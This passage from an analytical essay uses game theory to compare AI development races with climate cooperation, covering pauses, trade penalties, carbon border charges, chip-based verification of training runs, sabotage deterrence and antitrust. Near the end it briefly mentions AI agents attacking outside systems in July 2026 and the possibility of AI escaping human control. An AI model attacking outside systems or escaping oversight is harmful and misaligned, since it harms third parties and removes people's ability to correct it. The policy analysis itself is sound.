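Only one case allows a direct comparison between what a company does alone and what it thinks everyone should do. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, wants a law to stop developers from using a new frontier model to improve the next one for the first 60 to 90 days. Anthropic has promised to wait 14 days, though it may extend this later (Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026)). That is 16 to 23 per cent of the wait he recommends for the whole industry. Reuters attributes the gap to pressure from investors and competitors. The EU's two-part offer on its 2020 emissions target was similar.

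Whether developers would hold back if their rivals did also seems to depend on how much restraint is proposed. Amodei calls stopping AI development altogether "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first and partly because he expects great benefits from it. If everyone stopped, he would no longer have to worry about other states, but the benefits would still be lost. He may therefore be in a deadlock over a complete halt, while he and his rivals are in a trap over a slowdown of a few months.

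### Trap, excuse or advantage

Companies that ask for a common rule may be honestly describing a trap. They may also want to race and be using their rivals as an excuse, or they may want rules that protect their position, as critics of slowdowns have charged. A single company can have all three motives, and its executives may disagree with one another.

The unilateral pauses are some evidence against the idea that all the talk is an excuse. A company that only wanted to race would not have abandoned a training run, or delayed its next model less than two weeks after its initial public offering, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's lobbying points the other way. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, noted that Amodei's public position conflicts with some of the company's earlier lobbying. 爱范儿 describes a draft law that Anthropic promoted, which would have narrowed the government's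 power to intervene in AI development and limited the authority of the states. In his November essay, by contrast, Amodei wanted federal law to be a minimum that states could exceed. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei about that, but thinks Anthropic makes short-term sacrifices for safety only some of the time.

Share prices have so far been a poor test of whether a slowdown would be a cartel in disguise, which investors should expect to raise the companies' profits. Martin reports that AI stocks fell in the days after the September endorsements, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had sold shares to the public yet, and companies that sell chips to AI developers would lose from a slowdown whatever its motive. Anthropic's shares have traded since 19 November, so later announcements will be more informative. If the shares fell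 when Anthropic slowed alone and rose when every company had to slow, investors would evidently believe in the trap. That would not show that the danger is real, since an ordinary cartel would produce the same pattern.

Two proposals from leaders of AI companies don't look like attempts to freeze the current ranking. Amodei's waiting period would apply mainly to companies at or near the frontier, so it would help smaller rivals catch up. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day, Altman and Brockman proposed a limit on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, which would also let others catch up. But a cap far above what anyone can build would slow nobody for years, and mandatory audits, like expensive licences, would favour large companies. Amodei also wants to keep restricting chip exports to China, which holds back foreign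 competitors whatever its effect on safety.

The new Congress may provide a better test of companies' motives. A company that is really trapped by competition should support a bill that binds all its rivals, even if it would lose its lead, and should lobby for the same thing in private as in public. A company that is using the trap as an excuse will keep supporting regulation in principle but object to every bill. One that wants an advantage over its rivals will support expensive licences but oppose limits on the pace of AI development.

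OpenAI faces a test sooner than that. In September Altman wanted rival labs to join a voluntary pause, and Anthropic has since delayed its next model by at least six weeks. If OpenAI's speed depends on what its rivals do, it now has a reason to slow down too, provided it believes Anthropic. If it continues at full speed after outside evaluators confirm the delay, its leaders were probably not waiting for rivals to slow down.

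## Can restraint be checked and enforced?

OpenAI can respond to Anthropic's delay only if it can tell whether Anthropic has stopped training. Even then, it may prefer to use the time to catch up. Governments and rivals can try to change that choice by penalising those who press ahead, rewarding those who hold back, exposing cheating early, or letting each actor promise to hold back if the others do.

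In the worked example near the start, with a gain of 4, a prize of 6 and a harm of 8, an actor gains 2 by pressing ahead, whatever its rival does. A penalty of more than 2 would stop it, and so would a reward of more than 2 for holding back. If cheating is detected only one time in five, the penalty has to be above 10. With a prize of 30 and the same detection rate, it would have to be above 130. A penalty that works when the prize is small and cheating is easy to detect may therefore fail when the prize is larger and rivals are more secretive.

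### Trade bans and the ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the best example of a treaty that penalties helped succeed. It mainly targeted chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals used in refrigerators and spray cans and to clean electronics. According to the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997), members stopped buying CFCs from non-members in January 1990 and stopped selling to them in January 1993. They also agreed to refuse non-members' refrigerators and other products containing CFCs. Duncan Brack, a researcher on trade and the environment, notes that non-members who kept to the treaty's limits were exempt.

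South Korea could probably have managed without foreign suppliers. Its factories made 36 per cent of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52 per cent a year later. Early estimates also put the cost of switching to substitutes well above the aid it could expect. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty required members to consider banning imports from non-members of goods made with CFCs, even if the goods no longer contained any. South Korea joined in 1992. A year later the members gave up on that ban because nobody could detect whether a circuit board had been cleaned with CFCs. South Korea seems to have joined partly to avoid a penalty that nobody could have enforced, although the OECD lists other reasons, including technical help and ten extra years to comply.

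The penalty grew as more countries joined, since an outsider had fewer trading partners left. In Barrett's example of 100 states, an outsider loses 1.5 by joining, so only three states sign. Now suppose each member's trade ban reduces every outsider's payoff by 0.05 and leaves the members' payoffs unchanged. With ten members, an outsider loses only 0.5 by staying out, so it still doesn't join. With more than 30, it loses more than 1.5, so every outsider joins. The ban turns a prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma, in which the difficulty is recruiting the first 30 members.

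### Climate clubs

In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist Nordhaus proposed a similar penalty for carbon. Club members would keep their carbon prices above an agreed minimum and put a uniform tariff on all imports from non-members. The tariff would not depend on how much carbon went into each product, because its purpose would be to make countries join. Nordhaus worked out what the United States would do if all the other rich countries had joined and the minimum price was $25 a tonne.

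| American choice | Cost of cutting emissions | Benefit from less climate damage | Effect on trade | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay out, no tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | 0 | 7.0 |
| Join, no tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 0 | −1.2 |
| Stay out, 4% tariff | −0.3 | 7.3 | −15.6 | −8.6 |
| Join, 4% tariff | −11.9 | 10.7 | 36.7 | 35.5 |

*Billions of dollars a year, at 2011 prices.*

Joining the club leaves the United States $8.2 billion a year worse off without a tariff and $44.1 billion better off with one. Most of the change comes from the $36.7 billion it gains by taxing countries still outside, and that gain disappears once everybody has joined. With a 2 per cent tariff and every other country in the club, leaving would cost the United States about $10 billion a year in trade and save it about $8.2 billion, so it would be only slightly better off staying.

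Nordhaus then let 15 regions decide whether to join. None did without a tariff.

| Minimum carbon price | Cut in emissions if all join | What tariffs achieve |
|---|---|---|
| $12.50 or $25 | 9% or 18% | Tariffs of 2 to 3% bring in all or nearly all regions |
| $50 | 36% | A 5% tariff achieves over 90% of the possible gain |
| $100 | 72% | Even a 10% tariff does not bring everyone in |

The club works worst when the damage is greatest, because the minimum price equals the damage that a tonne does worldwide, while the tariff for staying out hurts a country equally in each case. A large country that bears a tenth of the damage would set a price of $2.50 by itself in the $25 case and $10 in the $100 case, so joining means raising its price by $22.50 or $90.

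Unlike the threats in Barrett's repeated game, a small tariff benefits the countries that impose it, so they have no reason to forgive an outsider. This benefit depends on Nordhaus's assumption that outsiders do not retaliate. In April 2025 the United States and China retaliated against each other's tariffs until both countries' tariffs exceeded 100 per cent.

A smaller club might still reduce emissions. In a version by Iverson (2024), outsiders avoid the tariff if their carbon price is a fixed fraction of the members' average. Members then have a reason to raise their own price, because outsiders must raise theirs to stay exempt. Abatement reaches a third of the efficient level, four and a half times the level without the scheme. But the club's stable core is the EU and the United States, and the United States has just left the Paris Agreement.

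### Europe's border charge

The EU already has a narrower penalty. Since 1 January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism has covered imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity, according to S&P Global. Importers must buy a certificate for each tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in making the goods. Mondaq reports that the price for the first quarter was €75.36, and that importers get deductions for the free permits that EU producers still receive and for any carbon price already paid abroad. Importers haven't paid anything yet, because certificates for 2026 imports go on sale on 1 February 2027 (Silva, *European Commission outlines CBAM certificate purchase and surrender timetable*, 2026).

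Suppose a foreign mill emits 2 tonnes of carbon dioxide for each tonne of steel. Leaving free permits aside, the EU's border charge on that tonne of steel is about €151. If the mill's own government charges it €40 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the EU collects only €71, and the other €80 stays in the mill's country. The mill pays the same in total, so its government may as well collect the money. In November the EU set rules for this deduction and recognised carbon pricing systems in countries including Turkey, China, India, South Korea and the United Kingdom. Haas (2026), in *EU sets rules for deducting third-country carbon costs under CBAM*, explains that only the price actually paid after rebates counts, and that the price must apply to goods sold at home as well as to exports.

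That last rule weakens the incentive. A country that sends a twentieth of its steel to the EU would have to tax all of its steel to avoid the charge on that twentieth. Its coal power stations mostly escape the charge, because it exports little of their electricity. Nordhaus thought such charges would do little to increase participation in a treaty, and the EU had another purpose. Neder (2026), in *A guide to the EU CBAM*, describes the charge as a replacement for free permits, which protected European industry from competitors with lower carbon costs. In terms of the worked example, the charge shrinks the prize a rival can take from Europe, so Europe can hold back at less risk.

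India and South Africa have repeatedly objected that the EU imposed its carbon border charge unilaterally, according to the Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report's *The EU’s Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (2026). The EU is still extending it. The Council of the EU's *Carbon border adjustment mechanism* (2026) announced a provisional deal with the European Parliament on 1 December to strengthen the charge. The charge would cover 417 more products further down the supply chain from 2028, with an emergency brake if prices spike, according to Silva's *European Council, Parliament provisionally agree CBAM downstream extension* (2026).

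### Shutting out an AI developer

The closest equivalent for AI is to make safety a condition for selling to a large market. In *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle*, MacCarthy (2026) suggests that the United States should require cloud providers and sites such as Hugging Face to host foreign open models only if they have passed the same safety tests as American ones. Chinese developers have something to lose, since their open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models. MacCarthy thinks a boycott aimed only at Chinese models would be much harder to enforce. Other countries have seen Washington cut off access to American models without warning and would hesitate to depend on American models alone.

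Like the product rules described earlier, a safety test doesn't limit how fast a developer moves. It also doesn't restrain an army, which can use a model without selling it.

Withholding chips would be a stronger penalty, and closer to the Montreal Protocol's. A single Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, so a small club of countries could refuse to supply outsiders. An outsider would then have to build its own chip industry, as China is trying to do. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022. Under Montreal, South Korea could end the threat to its exports by joining the treaty, but China cannot regain access to the chips by agreeing to slow its AI development. The restrictions may therefore slow China down, but they give it no reason to restrain itself.

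Tariffs would also be a weaker deterrent in AI. Nordhaus's tariffs work because the modest trade loss from staying out of the climate club outweighs the modest cost of joining. A government that expected AI to give it lasting military dominance would accept a great deal of lost trade.

### Paying for restraint

Montreal's penalties alone did not bring in the largest developing countries. Few developing countries besides Mexico had joined by 1990, and India and China, which together had nearly 40 per cent of the world's people, made clear they would join only if they received enough money. Richer members therefore set up a fund to pay the extra cost of switching to substitutes. They provided $160 million for 1991 to 1993, plus $80 million to cover India and China. By 1997, 163 countries had ratified the treaty. The OECD concluded that the fund brought in enough countries to make the trade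 bans effective against nearly everyone else.

The same method is much harder to afford for carbon, because fossil fuels are a far larger part of every economy than CFCs were. Rewards can also encourage the harm they are meant to prevent. Under the Kyoto Protocol's credit schemes, some chemical factories earned so much by destroying a waste gas that they produced more of it.

In AI, rewarding careful teams by helping them go faster has one advantage over penalising careless ones, because nobody knows exactly how large the risk of a setback is, and a reward does not hold back useful work if the risk turns out to be low. Han and colleagues modelled a race much like the one in the earlier experiment. In their model, if a careless team moves one and a half times as fast as a careful one, teams choose safety anyway when the risk is above 78 per cent. Between 33 and 78 per cent, they are careless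 although everyone would be better off if they were careful. Below 33 per cent, speed is better for society too, so a penalty only holds back useful work.

Customers will not reward restraint on their own. Askell and colleagues point out that buyers cannot directly judge how safe a complex model is, so they cannot pay more for a safer one. Governments could provide the reward instead by buying only from developers who pass an inspection. For rival states, the obvious reward is a guaranteed share of the benefits, but the winner would have to hand over that share after becoming strong enough to refuse.

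### What inspectors can see

New START, a treaty signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads each. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors chose a base at short notice and picked a missile there. Their hosts opened the missile with its warheads under covers, and the inspectors compared the number of covered objects with the number declared. This let them check the count without learning how the warheads worked. The treaty did not limit warheads in storage, and inspectors could not count them. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

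Secret sites are a harder problem. International inspectors visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities throughout the 1980s and reported nothing wrong. After the 1991 Gulf War, they learned that Iraq had been running a weapons programme, partly in buildings they had never entered at the same site.

Carbon is easier to check than warheads, because a country's emissions depend mainly on how much fuel it burns. But fuel statistics can be wrong. In 2015 revised figures showed that China had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal a year than it had reported. Measurements of the air can expose cheating. Around 2013 factories in eastern China apparently began making a banned CFC again. In 2018 scientists reported an unexplained rise in emissions of the gas, and in 2019 they traced much of it to the region. Emissions then fell quickly. The five-year delay did limited damage to the ozone layer,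 but a delay that long could be far too long in an AI race, where Fudenberg and Koh found that pacing can fail if a rival can race unseen for long enough.

Most proposals for checking an AI agreement begin with chips, because the largest training runs need tens of thousands of them or more.

| What inspectors check | What they could see | What they could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | How many advanced chips each buyer receives | Smuggled chips and secret production |
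| Data centres | Location, size and use of electricity | Whether the chips are training a model or serving customers |
| Training runs | The computing power used, if chips keep a record | Runs on unregistered chips, and methods that need fewer chips |
| Finished models | How a model performs in tests | Models that the developer conceals, and abilities that the tests do not bring out |

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a way to check training runs. Each chip would occasionally save a digital fingerprint of the model it was training. Inspectors would read the fingerprints from a random sample of chips, ask the developer for records of the training that produced them, and rerun parts of that training to check that the results matched. Sampling makes this practical. If a developer used a tenth of its registered chips for a secret run, inspecting 29 chips would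 give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them. If it used a hundredth, inspectors would need to check 299 chips for the same chance.

Sampling cannot find chips missing from the register, and there may be many. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimate that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024. Better training methods also make smaller sites more dangerous. If the number of chips needed to reach a given capability halves every year, a training run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 3,000 in five years. A slowdown of a few months therefore looks much easier to verify than a permanent limit. Among American companies, the outside auditors provided for in the White House Accord could confirm a pause if the companies gave them access to the training records.

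### Threatening sabotage

A state that can neither inspect nor tax a rival can still threaten to sabotage its AI project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, by cyberattack if possible and by striking data centres if necessary. If every state expects this, none has much to gain by making such a bid. They call the idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War, and think it already describes the position of the great powers.

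The threat of sabotage deters only if it is reliable. In the worked example with a prize of 30, pressing ahead alone is worth 26. If a sabotaged project costs its owner 10, pressing ahead is still worthwhile unless sabotage is at least 72 per cent likely to succeed. With a prize of 100, the threshold is 91 per cent. Past sabotage has been less effective than that. Around 2010 a computer worm, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges, and Iran replaced them within months. An AI developer can protect itself against sabotage by keeping copies of its model in several places.

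Unlike a missile launch, which is unmistakable, a bid for AI dominance may look like an ordinary company training its next product. A rival might therefore attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. The more effective attacks are also harder to threaten credibly. A cyberattack is a believable threat but may cause only a short delay. Bombing would do more, but a state that bombed a nuclear power's data centres would risk a nuclear war, so the threat may not be believed. Patell and Guest report that researchers differ dramatically on how likely such preventive attacks are, with Hendrycks and his co-authors among those who think them most likely.

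Fear of sabotage also encourages developers to hide and scatter their computers, which would make inspections harder. Hendrycks and his co-authors want states to reduce these dangers by agreeing on which projects are acceptable, building data centres far from cities and allowing some inspection. If states did all that, the threat of sabotage would serve mainly as a penalty for breaking an agreement they could already check.

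Patell and Guest propose reassuring rivals instead, but they see two difficulties. Breaking a promise might seriously harm a country today but do it little harm once AI has made it far stronger, and a later government may want different things. But rivals are unsure whether AI can bring dominance at all, so the promise only has to keep their fear below the level that would lead them to start a war.

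Nobody proposes this kind of deterrence for carbon. One more coal plant adds too little to the danger to be worth fighting a war over, but a single AI project might add enough.

### Promises that wait for the others

A pledge can be written to take effect only after enough others have signed it. The Montreal Protocol needed ratification by at least 11 countries that together used two thirds of the world's CFCs and related chemicals before it took effect. The first countries to ratify it therefore did not have to act alone.

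In the earlier trust dilemma, where a catastrophe means a loss of 12, an actor has to be 83 per cent sure that its rival will hold back before it does the same. It can sign a pledge that binds it only if its rival signs too without having to trust that rival, because if the rival refuses, both race and get −8, which is no worse than before. Once both have signed, it still risks being the only one to keep the pledge, so it needs to be 83 per cent confident in the inspections. Responding after a rival cheats may be too late. In Han and colleagues' model, a team that copies its rival's last move does not make the race any safer, presumably because the careless team may already have won.

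Large groups have trouble choosing how many signatures a treaty should need to take effect. In Barrett's example, a treaty that starts only when all 100 states have signed gives each state a choice between a payoff of 97.5 and a payoff of 0, so all should sign. But if one refuses, the other 99 would still gain by starting without it, and the one that refuses may count on that. If they cannot drop the requirement that all sign, every state has a veto. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which opened for signature in 1996, has never entered into force because some of the 44 named countries that must ratify it have not done so. Conditional pledges therefore suit a handful of AI developers better than nearly two hundred governments. The developers also need them more, since one that stays out could cause the whole harm.

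Antitrust law can stop companies from agreeing to hold back, an obstacle that states do not face. In the United States, the Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements in restraint of trade, and courts usually condemn a deal between rivals to limit output without asking whether it did any good. Courts have not accepted safety as an excuse. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down an engineering society's rule against competing on price, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous designs. The Court replied that the law is based on the assumption that competition is beneficial, and that only Congress could decide otherwise.

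European law is more flexible, because it allows some agreements whose benefits reach consumers. But regulators there have good reason to distrust technical cooperation. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. The companies had held regular technical meetings, which they could have used to develop cleaner cars.

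American AI companies can still share safety research and jointly ask for a law, but a joint pause would be legally safer with an exemption from antitrust law. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives those who follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used this power to coordinate medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic. An exemption for AI could cover pauses in training but not agreements about prices or customers, and could require officials to attend the companies' meetings.

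A law that imposed the pause directly would need no exemption, because companies would be obeying the government rather than coordinating with rivals. Neither the law nor an exemption would bind developers in China. Congress could therefore pass a limit that takes effect only when China adopts a matching one and inspectors can check both.

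## Do climate change and AI competition share one structure?

Conditional pledges and threats of sabotage both seem more workable in AI than in climate policy. Differences like these might mean that climate change and AI competition have different structures, or that they share one structure and differ only in degree. To decide, we need to compare the features that determine which game the actors are playing.

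### How efforts combine

Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* uses city walls to explain a distinction that another economist, Jack Hirshleifer, had studied in 1983. In the case Hirshleifer called summation, two people build a wall and the city's safety depends on the total amount of work they do. In the weakest-link case, attackers will climb over the lowest stretch, so safety depends on whoever worked less. In the best-shot case, each person builds a separate wall and only the higher one matters.

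Varian worked out what two self-interested actors would do in each case. Suppose A, acting alone, would find 5 units of work worthwhile, and B, who has more to lose, would do 8. If the total effort counts, B does all 8 and A does nothing, because each unit from A would only lead B to do one fewer. The same happens if only the best effort counts. If the weakest effort counts, neither gains by doing more than the other, so they do equal amounts, anywhere from 0 to 5 units. Both would be best off at 5, but each will do that much only if it expects the other to.

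Actors whose efforts add up therefore tend to free ride, while those in a weakest-link problem face something close to a trust dilemma. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) confirmed this pattern in the laboratory. People free rode least when the weakest effort determined the group's outcome and most when only the best effort did.

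Barrett extended the idea in his 2007 book *Why Cooperate?*, which sorts global public goods into five types. A global public good benefits every country, including those that didn't help provide it. In *Friendly AI as a global public good*, Grace (2016) applied these types to a future in which governments control the development of superintelligence.

| Type | What the result depends on | Example from climate change | Example from AI |
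|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate effort | Everyone's total effort | Cutting emissions | Limiting gradual harms from widespread use |
| Weakest link | Whoever does least | No obvious example | Preventing an accident that any developer could cause |
| Single best effort | Whoever does best | Geoengineering | Working out how to control superintelligence |
| Mutual restraint | Countries not doing something | Not using geoengineering recklessly | Not seizing AI's benefits for one country |
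| Coordination | Countries doing the same thing | Common rules for counting emissions | Common definitions and tests |

*Barrett classified emissions cuts and geoengineering, and Grace classified the control of superintelligence and the sharing of its benefits. The other examples are illustrations.*

Climate change and AI competition each include several types of problem, so a government could free ride on one part and cooperate easily on another. The United States and China already cooperate a little on AI definitions, for example, where neither gives up an advantage by using the same terms. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026) describes a glossary of AI terms that American and Chinese researchers wrote together and updated in January 2026, when their governments were cooperating on hardly anything else in AI.

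Grace expects that, without a race, some country would probably make a serious attempt to solve the control problem, because it would benefit enough to fund the work on its own. But Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025) point out in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* that research that makes AI safer often makes it more capable too, so a country may keep its results secret to protect its lead. In that case, even a successful best effort would not protect everyone.

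### Who can cause the harm, and what they gain

Barrett's types do not cover what an actor can win from its rivals. *Collective Action on Artificial Intelligence* (De Neufville, 2021) summarises a classification by Robert de Neufville and Seth Baum that does. They ask whether each actor's interests converge with the group's or diverge from them, and whether the result depends on one actor or many. They also ask whether a good is excludable, meaning its owner can keep others from using it, and whether it is rivalrous, meaning one actor's use leaves less for others.

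A stable climate is a public good, since no one can be excluded from it and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. A lead in AI is a private good, because only one developer can be first and it can refuse to share what it has built. AI competition combines this private good with a public one, safety, and a developer can increase its lead by providing less safety. According to De Neufville and Baum, an AI race could bring useful AI sooner, but it becomes a problem when the wish to finish first conflicts with the general interest in safety.

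Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) sorts dangerous technologies by who can do the damage. In a Type-2b vulnerability, many actors each gain by doing slight damage, and together they devastate civilisation. In a Type-2a vulnerability, one powerful actor can devastate civilisation alone and has an incentive to do so. Emissions resemble Type-2b, although Bostrom's example is an imaginary world that warms by 15 or 20°C instead of about 3°C. His high threshold for devastation is the death of 15 per cent of humanity or the loss of more than half the world economy for over a decade.

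Type-2a includes actors who do not want a disaster but accept a risk of one. Before the first nuclear test, American scientists calculated that the explosion would not ignite the atmosphere. Bostrom imagines that they had instead found a 1 per cent chance that it would, and needed ten more years to rule it out. They would have wanted everyone to wait, but might have gone ahead for fear that Germany would get the bomb first. An AI race with a known risk of catastrophe has the same structure.

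If the scientists wrongly expected the benefits to outweigh the risk, and so would have gone ahead even with a reliable agreement to wait, Bostrom would instead class the disaster as Type-0 and blame bad luck rather than a failure to coordinate. AI developers who are in a deadlock and underestimate the danger would be in the same position, so better evidence might help them but a treaty would not.

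### Comparing the two cases

| Feature | Climate change | AI competition | Main dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| How harm arises | It adds up | Some adds up, and one developer may be enough for the worst | Whether one developer could cause a catastrophe |
| Prize | Small | Large | How long a lead in AI lasts |
| Actors that matter | Four produce over half of emissions | A handful at the frontier | Whether to count those following behind |
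| Seeing what rivals do | Fairly easy | Hard | How much inspectors could learn from chips |
| Undoing mistakes | Very slow | Easy for some, perhaps impossible for the worst | Whether people could lose control of AI for good |
| Who bears the harm | Mostly other countries and later generations | Everyone, including the developers | How much harm the developers expect |
| Cost of restraint over time | Falling | Probably rising | Whether safety research can reverse the trend |

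There is very strong evidence that the harm from carbon dioxide adds up. The world warms by about 0.45°C for every trillion tonnes emitted, so a country that emits a billion tonnes adds roughly 0.0005°C, whatever other countries do. A tipping point would make some tonnes much more harmful than others, but the total emitted would still determine when the world reached it. Geoengineering is an exception, because one country could cool the whole planet by spraying particles into the upper atmosphere, and this might disrupt other countries' rainfall.

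We have much less evidence for AI. OpenAI's agents attacked outside systems in July 2026, which showed that one developer can harm outsiders without any contribution from its rivals, but the attack was nowhere near a global catastrophe. Other harms from AI would add up across firms, such as the gradual loss of human control that Hendrycks describes, in which many firms each hand over a little more control. Careful developers might also be able to use their own AI to contain a careless developer's AI. If so, one careless developer could not cause the worst harm alone, at least while the careful ones were ahead.

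In climate policy, the gain from pressing ahead while others hold back seems small. In economic models, when a group of countries cuts emissions by 100 tonnes, 5 to 25 tonnes typically reappear elsewhere, partly because factories move. This hurts a steel town, but most of an economy stays where it is. Dasdan grades the incentive to press ahead as only Medium for climate change, on the grounds that countries can adapt to a competitive disadvantage.

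He grades AI as Extreme on the assumption that a loser might never recover, which China Focus disputes. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched leading Western ones at a fraction of the cost. China Focus argues that this proves neither country can keep a lasting monopoly, but it shows only that a rival could catch up with the AI of early 2025, before AI did much of the research on its successors.

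Sources disagree about which case has more actors. The earlier contrast between a few AI companies and nearly two hundred governments overstates the difference, because China, the United States, India and the European Union produce about 55 per cent of the world's greenhouse gases. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes AI development as involving more diverse actors than climate change, and Dasdan grades the number of actors as High in both cases. The answer depends on how long restraint has to last. A few companies could agree to pause for several months, but a permanent limit would also have to bind everyone who could later reach the same capability with cheaper chips and better methods.

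The number of actors matters more when any one of them can cause the whole harm. As before, ten actors who are each 95 per cent likely to hold back have only about a 60 per cent chance of all doing so. If each actor causes only part of the harm, a lapse matters much less, because on average the group still avoids 95 per cent of the total.

Fuel statistics make emissions easier to check than AI training runs. The blog essay *Why AGI is not like climate change* (2025) compares AI with nuclear weapons, whose tests produce seismic and atmospheric signals more distinctive than anything a training run gives off.

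Reversibility is less clear-cut. The same essay describes climate cooperation as decades of "small, reversible decisions". The decisions are small, so governments get many chances to respond to one another, but they are not fully reversible. Of the carbon dioxide that countries emit today, 15 to 40 per cent will still be in the air after a thousand years unless somebody pays to remove it. An AI company can correct a faulty model on its own servers within hours, but it cannot recall a model that people have already downloaded. If AI escaped human control altogether, there might be no later chance to correct the mistake.

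The harm from both carbon emissions and AI falls partly on outsiders, but AI could do far more harm to the actor responsible. The United States has about 4 per cent of the world's people and might bear roughly that share of the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide, which is a small loss for a rich country. In a human extinction, it would lose everything. An AI developer that believes in such a risk therefore has a selfish reason for caution that a coal company lacks. But nearly every country takes part in climate talks, whereas Blomquist and colleagues worry that a few decision-makers could settle AI safety among themselves, leaving most of the people at risk without a say.

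### Whether time helps

Cheap solar panels and batteries have lowered the cost of cutting emissions. *Why AGI is not like climate change* argues that climate cooperation should also become easier as damage builds up, because polluting becomes less attractive. The prisoner's dilemma then turns into a stag hunt, in which each side does best by cooperating if the others do. AI has no such mechanism, because a leader's advantage does not shrink with use the way a fisherman's catch shrinks as the fish run out.

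Cheaper technology is a better reason for hope than accumulated damage. A country deciding whether to burn more coal should care about the harm from the next tonne. Damage that has already happened is the same whatever the country chooses, so it gives the country a new reason to stop only if it makes each further tonne more harmful or changes what voters want.

For AI developers, by contrast, holding back probably gets harder over time. As AI research speeds up, a week's delay sets them back further, and cheaper computing lets more competitors enter. Safety research could offset this by reducing how much they need to slow down, but only if it keeps up with capabilities. Its slow progress is one reason people want a pause.

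### Both cases in the worked example

In the example near the start, an actor that pressed ahead received a gain, g, and a prize, w, taken from its rival. Emissions fit the version in which harm adds up and the prize is close to zero. The country described earlier would pay $40 to avoid a tonne of carbon dioxide and bears 2 per cent of the damage, so it will make the cut by itself only if a tonne does more than $2,000 of damage worldwide. If cutting also loses it $10 in business to foreign rivals, that threshold rises to $2,500. The prize makes the trap somewhat worse, but the trap would exist without it because 98 per cent of the damage falls on others.

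AI may involve both kinds of harm from the example. Let every actor that presses ahead add a harm h to each of them, and let the first one to do so also cause a loss H, which a second does not increase. If the rival is holding back, an actor that presses ahead gains g + w and suffers h + H. If the rival is already pressing ahead, the actor still gains g + w by joining in, but the extra harm it suffers is only h. There are three possible results:

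- If h is larger than g + w, each actor holds back whatever the other does.
- If g + w lies between h and h + H, they are in a trust dilemma.
- If g + w is larger than h + H, pressing ahead is dominant.

The next table keeps the gain at 4 and the harm from one actor at 12, and changes only the prize and the kind of harm.

| Prize | All the harm adds up | Half adds up, half happens once | All the harm happens once |
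|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Harmony | Harmony | Trust dilemma |
| 6 | Harmony | Trust dilemma | Trust dilemma |
| 20 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma |

When all the harm adds up and there is no prize, a harm of 12 is more than enough to make both actors stop. With a prize of 20, they keep racing unless the harm exceeds 24. When all the harm happens once, the actors need to trust each other even without a prize, because an actor that expects its rival to cause the disaster anyway gains 4 by joining in.

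A smaller prize also helps in a trust dilemma. If all the harm happens once, removing the prize of 6 lowers the confidence an actor needs in its rival from 83 to 33 per cent. If the prize stays at 6 but half the harm adds up, the actor needs 67 per cent confidence. In general, the confidence needed is (g + w − h)/H.

Nobody knows where AI belongs in this table. Gan's estimate that the contest accounts for about two thirds of the avoidable danger would put AI near the bottom, but that estimate rests on assumed values. Katzke and Futerman would put AI higher up and to the right. Different developers may also belong in different places in the table, since each acts on its own beliefs about the prize and the danger.

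### One remedy or two

One argument that climate change and AI competition share one structure is that the same few quantities describe both. In each case the actors free ride on one another and also compete, countries for factories and AI developers for a prize. The best argument is that the most important remedy, a common rule that everyone trusts, would end either a prisoner's dilemma or a trust dilemma. A negotiator could therefore start work without knowing which one the actors are in.

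Varian analyzed how a court could use liability to get the right amount of care. When safety depends on everyone's combined effort, the court can fine the actor who could most cheaply have prevented a failure, with the fine equal to everyone else's losses. When safety depends on the weakest effort, making actors pay for every failure does not generally work, so the court has to set a standard of care and charge only those who fell below it. Varian notes that such a standard also works when safety depends on combined effort. A minimum carbon price and a minimum level of AI safety could therefore be versions of one policy, provided that someone can set and enforce them.

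The opposing argument is that changing the numbers can change the game, and so change the effect of any measure short of a common rule, such as going first. In Varian's model, if efforts add up and one actor commits to more, the other does correspondingly less, so going first achieves nothing until the first actor is doing more than the other would have done alone. In a weakest-link problem, the second actor matches the first up to the level that suits it, and both reach the best equilibrium.

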